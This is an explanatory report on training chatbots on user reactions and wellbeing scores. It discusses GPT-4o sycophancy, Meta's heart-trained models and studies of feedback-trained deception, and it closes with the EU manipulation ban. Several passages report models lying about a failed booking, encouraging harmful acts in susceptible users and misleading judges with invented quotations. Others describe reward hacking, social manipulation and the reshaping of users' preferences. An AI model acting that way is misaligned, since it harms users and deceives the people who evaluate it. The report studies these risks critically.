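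The models learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one, and the models began to end conversations that users had not finished. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and a highly scored reply said how nice it had been to chat and wished them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A model trained on minutes of use would be unlikely to keep saying goodbye, so the choice of reaction matters a great deal.

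Han and colleagues write that their models maintained helpfulness and safety. That is a fair summary of the moderate version, but the other version lost 16% on helpfulness. Han and colleagues also analysed the prompts as if they were independent, although one user can send many prompts and leave many hearts. Allowing for this would widen the margins of error. The 9.7% gain in hearts, with a p-value of .034, might no longer be significant, though the 28% gain probably still would be. The experiment didn't follow up the users, so it can't show whether the cheerful versions helped or harmed them.

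### Simulated users who reward bad advice

About half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a more extreme version of the problem in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down, trained it on those reactions, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

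In each of four settings, the simulated users sometimes rewarded a harmful reply. For example, some wanted the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. They tended to give a thumbs down if the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a setting that resembled therapy, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave a thumbs up for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. Before training, the model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

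Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent, and it still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Even if it misled every susceptible user, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two bad ones.

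Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety data to the training mix did little to change the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the total. It also improved scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users may never notice this kind of steering, though they are likely to discover a false booking eventually.

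The results from Williams and colleagues show that if a small group of users rewards manipulation, a model can learn to identify those users. They don't show how often real feedback rewards manipulation, because the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, and they call one of the four unrealistic. The same problem appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it is unknown whether the much larger models of 2026 would behave the same way.

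### Convincing people of wrong answers

The simulated users wanted something that was bad for them or couldn't see what the model had done. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied real people who were trying to judge correctly. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described earlier.

One of their tasks was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a computer program. They trained one small model for each task, using a reward that imitated human judgment. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on earlier judges' verdicts. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check programs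 with a few simple tests. They then paid 35 people to judge the story answers in three minutes each, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs in ten minutes each.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, earlier judges | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
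| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly rose. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that the judges wrote. The judges checked the programs written after training at least as carefully as the earlier ones, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

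In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to replicate one of the story experiments and found serious problems in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to 482 before the model saw them. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Training under these conditions encourages a model to be persuasive and gives it little chance of learning to be correct. In their replication, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

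Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Training with the same kind of reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original setup, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the original decline.

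They replicated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human judges. The models that Wen and colleagues trained did mislead people more, but it is now doubtful that ordinary training on human approval would have the same effect. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is part of how people really evaluate AI. This is reasonable for the reward model, since few people could read a whole story in three minutes and check the argument too, but it is less convincing for the model that had to answer. The closest real situation is when the user can't see the evidence, such as when an AI agent reports running a test. Arena found in October 2026 that even the best agents sometimes report checks they never ran.

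Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users, and Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger. They distinguish between paid raters who follow instructions, as in Wen and colleagues' study, and users who react as they please. They note that training on users' reactions has already caused this kind of problem in a released product.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies have trained systems on users' reactions for much longer than chatbot developers have. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The company's randomised experiments had shown that this feed kept people on the site longer than one that showed the newest posts first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues,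 2025) tested whether people also wanted to see the posts it selected.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten posts in each person's engagement-based feed and the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked questions about each post, including whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

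Users slightly preferred the engagement-based feed to the chronological one overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political posts less (by 0.18). Posts in the engagement-based feed also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Engagement therefore predicted fairly well what people wanted to see in general, but it was a bad predictor for politics, where people often respond to posts they would rather not have seen.

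Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed, mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore reduce anger and hostility overall, but it may also show people more posts that agree with them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the new feed reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

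The study covers only one moment. The third feed could draw on only about 20 posts per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had chosen. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues mention a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on people's hostility to the other party, so the changes in feeling may not last.

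Users may not mind a less provocative feed. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment comparing an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a third that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. With the third feed, people saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

### The case for using feedback anyway

Developers have good reasons to want users' reactions. Paid raters follow the company's guidelines, which Han and colleagues argue can miss what people actually use a chatbot for. Developers can also collect enormous numbers of reactions at almost no cost. OpenAI still considers them useful after its experience with GPT-4o, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

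Reactions also seem to predict whether people come back. At Meta, users whose share of heart reactions on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people can return to a product that does them no good. Han and colleagues also checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received, so Meta could use it to spot an unpopular update before release. However, none of those versions had been trained on hearts, so the result supports using the reward model to compare versions but is weaker evidence of what happens when a chatbot is trained directly to raise that score.

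*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system, argues that a company should train on users' real reactions rather than on a reward model's predictions of them, because a system can exploit the reward model's errors. In live tests, training on real feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. Real feedback removes prediction errors, but it doesn't address the difference between what people react to and what helps them, which seems to have caused most of the trouble with GPT-4o.

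The strongest argument for training on users' reactions is that other signals can limit the harm. Han and colleagues reduced the damage by giving heart reactions less weight, and they propose rewarding hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough. That should let the model say "bye" at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting. Social media companies have had some success with a similar approach. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking algorithm can make users more likely to stay.

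In the selection example, suppose that expert graders also score the 16 answers, and that their scores equal benefit plus an error with the same variance as benefit. Choosing by the experts' scores alone raises benefit by 1.25 units and leaves gratification unchanged. Choosing by an equally weighted sum of the experts' scores and users' ratings raises benefit by 1.44 units, because two imperfect measures of benefit are better than one, but also raises gratification by 0.72 units. The extra 0.19 units of benefit justify equal weighting only if each unit of gratification reduces welfare by less than about 0.27 units. Giving users' ratings a very small weight is worthwhile as long as that reduction is less than about 0.5 units.

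That harm probably varies by subject. It should be small when someone asks about a spreadsheet formula and larger when they ask about a quarrel. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approving replies made people in a quarrel less willing to apologise. A developer could therefore reasonably train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from coding conversations and leave out those from conversations about relationships, although that is where Meta's gains in heart reactions were largest.

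## Making the user's wellbeing the target

Training on thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, so an obvious response is to train on something closer to what users need. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (August 2026) that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply.

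### The case for a wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues accept preference ratings for work such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result at once, but object to relying on them for advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions. In their main example, someone keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest, and the chatbot keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable, and a rater who sees only that one will probably like it. Over several weeks, the replies may keep the user from facing the truth, an effect that ratings of single replies don't measure.

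Developers could measure wellbeing through later outcomes, but these are hard to train on. If someone has 50 conversations in a month and then fills in a questionnaire, the score doesn't show which conversations helped. If one well-judged reply raises wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations, a developer would need about 210,000 people per group to detect the effect, by the rule of thumb given earlier. A thumbs up, by contrast, arrives within seconds and applies to a particular reply.

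Anderson and colleagues therefore want to start with measurement. Users who agree would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, and researchers would at first use the answers only for evaluation. Developers could train on them later if they proved valid. The paper suggests established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, along with outcomes specific to a decision, such as regret. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement here means being absorbed in an activity, not how much people use a product.

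The cheapest way to train a chatbot for wellbeing would be to grade single replies for behaviours that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or consider another person's view. A more expensive way is to train a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation. This is a reward model for outcomes, so a chatbot could learn to exploit its errors too. The most expensive way is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that leave people with less regret or more clarity.

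Users would also choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach that disagreed would have to briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

The paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites the British advice trial and the experiments in which approving replies made people less willing to apologise. These studies are good evidence of a problem with existing chatbots, but they don't show that a chatbot trained on PERMA scores would do better. The case for using such scores in evaluation is stronger than the case for training on them because a score can rank finished systems well and still be a bad training target, as the example of choosing among 16 answers showed.

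### Five ways to raise the score without helping

Suppose a companion app asks its users every Sunday how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and trains its chatbot to raise the answers. The easiest way might be to please people just before they answer. If the question always follows a conversation, the chatbot could become especially warm and complimentary on Sundays. Scores would jump, but the improvement would fade by Monday. Researchers could detect such a passing mood by texting the same question to randomly chosen users at other times and checking whether the improvement appears only straight after a conversation.

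The chatbot could also lower people's standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied with the habits she had wanted to change. Her satisfaction ratings would rise, but her diet and blood pressure would not improve. Researchers could also ask her to rate the life of the same invented person before and after she uses the assistant. If she now gives a higher mark to a man who lives on burgers, her standards have probably shifted. Such a shift isn't always harmful, since a student who stops seeing a mark of 90% as a failure would show the same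 pattern and probably be better off.

An AI system can also improve users' mood ratings by creating a need and then relieving it. For example, users might rate their mood at 6 before an evening conversation and 7 afterwards. Three months later, they might rate it at 4 before and 7 after, because they now find evenings without the chatbot hard to bear. The improvement per conversation has tripled, yet users feel worse beforehand and no better afterwards than they used to. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) call such tactics "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to shape what people want and perceive, earning short-term reward at the expense of their long-term wellbeing. They cite Replika chatbots that dissuaded users from deleting the app, and users of companion apps who were distressed when maintenance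 interrupted the service. Researchers could look for a fall over time in users' mood before conversations. They could also assign some users a break at random and check whether their mood drops below its original level.

A chatbot could also steer people away from worthwhile discomfort. For example, a man who dreads public speaking asks for help whenever his manager invites him to present, and the chatbot writes him a polite excuse each time. The data would show that his anxiety score fell and that he gave fewer presentations. If researchers randomly assigned similar people to either this chatbot or one that made them rehearse, the people who rehearsed might be more anxious in the first month but less anxious after a year, in which case a short study would rank the two chatbots in the wrong order. The Turkish pupils showed this pattern in learning when they got better practice grades but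 worse exam grades with GPT Base.

Finally, the average wellbeing score rises if unhappy users leave. Suppose 800 users average 7 and another 200 average 3, for an overall average of 6.2. If 150 of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to about 6.8, although nobody feels any better. A chatbot could drive these users away by being tedious to talk to about grief. Researchers could detect this by tracking the same individuals over time, comparing the starting scores of those who left and those who stayed, and contacting those who left.

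Better sampling can largely correct for badly timed questions and missing users, but not for what happened to Alice. She answers every question sincerely and on time, yet whether the assistant served her well depends on whether her earlier or later self should judge it.

### Which self should be the judge

AI researchers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state: the preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate the system. At each step the system takes an action $a_t$, and the state of the world $s$ and the person's state $\theta$ then change together with probability

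$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Because the action affects $\theta$, a system can get a higher score by changing the person who gives it. Anyone who wants to say how well the system did over $H$ steps must therefore choose which version of the person scores each step. If $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, three of the possibilities, each summed over all the steps, are

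$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t), \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

Suppose a woman whose friend has stopped answering talks to a chatbot for two weeks. Each week, the chatbot can either encourage her to see other people or keep her company itself. She starts out wanting human friends, but after one week of the chatbot's company she prefers the chatbot, and this change is permanent. Her scores for a week of each kind are:

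| | Encourages her to see people | Keeps her company |
|---|---|---|
| Her original self | +2 | −3 |
| Her changed self | +1 | +8 |

Two weeks of encouragement leave her values as they were and earn 2 + 2 = 4 points. Two weeks of company earn −3 in the first week, when she still wants friends, and +8 in the second, when her values have changed, for a total of 5. A chatbot trained to maximise the sum of her satisfaction at each moment will therefore keep her company. Two weeks of company are worth −6 by her original values and 16 by her changed values. A week of each does not get the highest total on any of these counts.

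Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the judge and find a serious drawback in each. In the example, they lead to these choices, assuming that she would have kept her original values if she had never used the chatbot:

| Whose judgment counts | What the chatbot does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Her self at each moment | Keeps her company | Rewards changing people if the change pays off later |
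| Her final self | Keeps her company | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Her initial self | Encourages her | Can hold people to wants they have outgrown |
| The self she would have become without AI | Encourages her | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Her self at each moment, with no influence on her values allowed | Encourages her | Leaves a tutor or therapist little to do |
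| Her self now, looking only one step ahead | Encourages her | Misses delayed harm |
| One self picked as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Every possible self, each of whom must find the system no worse than inaction | Encourages her | May permit nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule, and they also require the system to choose the best of the plans that pass. If doing nothing is worth 0 to both selves, encouragement passes because it is worth 4 points to her original self and 2 to her changed self. But if her changed self slightly disliked encouragement, at −1 a week instead of +1, neither encouragement nor company would pass, and the chatbot could only stay silent.

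We can't decide who should judge from the numbers alone. Suppose that "keeps her company" instead means making a child practise the piano, and "encourages her to see people" means letting the child watch television. The child hates practising at first (−3) and loves playing later (+8). Every number is the same, but many people would now side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues also note that changing the story in one of their own examples can make the influence look desirable, even though the mathematics stays the same.

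This matters for the proposal by Anderson and colleagues, because it is the later self who answers a follow-up about regret. A chatbot can reduce regret by helping people to decide well or by persuading them afterwards that they did. Having the system plan further ahead also has mixed effects. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he scores each further exposure at +100. The system's total score is back to zero after two steps and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove for a class of simple cases that if a system can keep a changed person more satisfied in the long run than an unchanged one, it will always change the person if it plans far enough ahead.

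Planning only for the next step isn't safe either. It can favour clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and this is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A wellbeing score collected after a month could therefore expose harms that a thumbs up misses, but it would also give the system a month to raise the score by changing the user. These examples show what a perfect optimiser would be rewarded for, but not how often real training would find such strategies. Training with simulated users who rewarded bad advice shows that it can find them.

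### What counts as being better off

Whether Alice has lost anything depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that. If it consists of pleasure and freedom from pain, she is better off as long as her contentment outweighs any later illness. If it consists of getting what one wants, the answer depends on whether her earlier or later wants count. Some who hold this view count only the wants a person would have if fully informed. Those would probably be closer to Alice's earlier wants if the assistant had soothed her by playing down the risks. On a third view, health, friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them, so Alice may be worse off however satisfied she feels.

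Each view has an awkward consequence. Under the first, a pleasant delusion is good for the person who has it, and under the second, an addict's next dose can count as a benefit. The third requires someone to list the goods, and that person may be wrong about a particular life. Anderson and colleagues don't endorse any of these views. They argue only that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide, which is compatible with all three.

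The choice of questionnaire still favours one view over another. A mood scale suits the first view, while the PERMA Profiler, which covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment, comes closer to the third. But the Profiler measures only a person's own sense of these things, so a chatbot could raise the accomplishment score by praising work that isn't very good.

Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the four-week trial of friendly and reserved models, and her colleagues start from psychological needs instead. They define socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life affect each other. A chatbot that remembers its user, adapts to her and does more and more for her can come to seem irreplaceable. It may then change both what she wants and how she judges it, so the goals developers are trying to align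 it with may shift as she uses it.

Kirk and colleagues argue that a good relationship with an AI should support competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of being connected to others). They describe a dilemma for each. Help with a task now can stop someone from learning to do it alone. Advice from a trusted companion can make a decision less the user's own. A companion that never argues can relieve loneliness but leave its user less able to handle conflict with people. Kirk and colleagues do not say how to weigh these needs against each other and present no new data, but they make it clearer what researchers should measure besides mood.

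A company that acts on any of these theories without asking users could be accused of paternalism, overriding or bypassing people's choices for their own good. Many adults would resent a chatbot that secretly decided they should call their mother more often. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be free to leave, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

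Letting users overrule the chatbot also favors their later wishes over their earlier ones. If Alice tells an assistant to refuse her requests for burgers and later asks for one, it can follow either her original instruction or her new request. Letting her cancel the instruction only after a day's delay would be a compromise, but somebody would still have to decide how long the delay should be.

Supporters of wellbeing training also reply that training on clicks and ratings already shapes people, without anyone choosing or checking the result. Carroll and colleagues argue that most AI systems that interact with people will affect their preferences whether or not developers intend it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that current training leaves users unchanged, but it doesn't show that a company may pick a theory of the good life and apply it to people who haven't agreed. The reply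 therefore supports measuring how every chatbot affects its users, and supports training for wellbeing only with users' informed consent.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Anderson and colleagues don't test any safeguards, so evidence for them has to come from studies with other aims. One safeguard is to reserve some outcomes for auditing and never train on them. Meta's separate helpfulness score showed the downside of training a chatbot to earn heart reactions, whereas OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had no such measure. Both cases support this separation, though neither involved a wellbeing score.

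An audit can easily become a target even if no model is trained on it, for example when a company tests ten versions of a chatbot and always releases the one with the best audit result. To help prevent this, an outside body could run the audit, keep its questions secret and use new participants each time.

Delayed and independent follow-up helps most against chatbots that please people just before a survey, and against the loss of unhappy users. The British advice trial reached nearly all its participants again within three weeks, but the Character.AI study lost most of its participants over about a year, so follow-up is practical over a few weeks and much harder over a year. Neither study tested whether follow-up can restrain a chatbot that is being trained to raise survey scores. Waiting longer also doesn't help in Alice's case, because she will still say she is satisfied. Follow-up requires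 collecting intimate information, and if people have to opt in, those who do may differ from those who don't.

Limits on attachment have been tested more directly. In the four-week trial, people who used reserved models were less sad at parting than those who used friendly ones, and their emotional health was no worse. The closest evidence on time limits is the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result may not apply to someone with few friends who talks to a companion every night. A daily limit could cut that person off in the middle of a crisis. Anderson and colleagues suggest a gentler response, in which the chatbot detects signs such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, points out the pattern and offers a different mode.

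The remaining safeguard is to check that users, on reflection, endorse how the system affects them. Kirk and colleagues want systems to help users recognise patterns they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". A researcher might show the woman in the example that she now spends two hours a day with the chatbot, up from 20 minutes, and no longer sees anyone on Fridays, then ask whether she is happy with that. People need to be shown such changes, since most of the novices who repaired programs noticed no difference between the agreeable chatbot and the corrective one.

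A stricter version would count a change as a benefit only if people said beforehand that they would welcome it and still approved of it afterwards. That would protect the earlier Alice, but it would also rule out changes that people learn to value only afterwards, as the child does with the piano. To test these safeguards directly, researchers could randomly assign people to an ordinary chatbot, one trained on wellbeing scores, or one trained on the same scores with the safeguards. A year later, they would compare the groups on measures that the developers had never seen.

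### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor would share responsibility for enforcement. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announces that a further ban has since taken effect, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

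That ban applies only if four conditions hold together, as the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain:

- A company or other organisation places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
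- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" does not require anyone to intend the manipulation. The Commission explicitly includes systems that learn manipulative techniques because these can game training on human feedback. It exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

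The Commission gives several examples of psychological harm, including a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban does not cover a humanlike, engaging companion that is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. It also does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards quitting smoking, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. That example would trouble someone who worries about paternalism, since the users may never have agreed to the hidden influence. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats awareness and consent as marks of lawful persuasion. Other laws may still forbid what this ban allows.

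The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and partly subjective. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that made people severely dependent to raise their scores, but probably not one that only complimented them before a survey. The four-week trial of friendly models suggests that significant harm would also be hard to prove from averages alone.

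The newer KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would address children's dependence more directly (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers of AI companions accessible to minors, and of some general chatbots, would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. Asking users each week how sad they feel when they part from the chatbot could give a provider an early warning within a month, but someone would still have to decide what level of sadness is too high.
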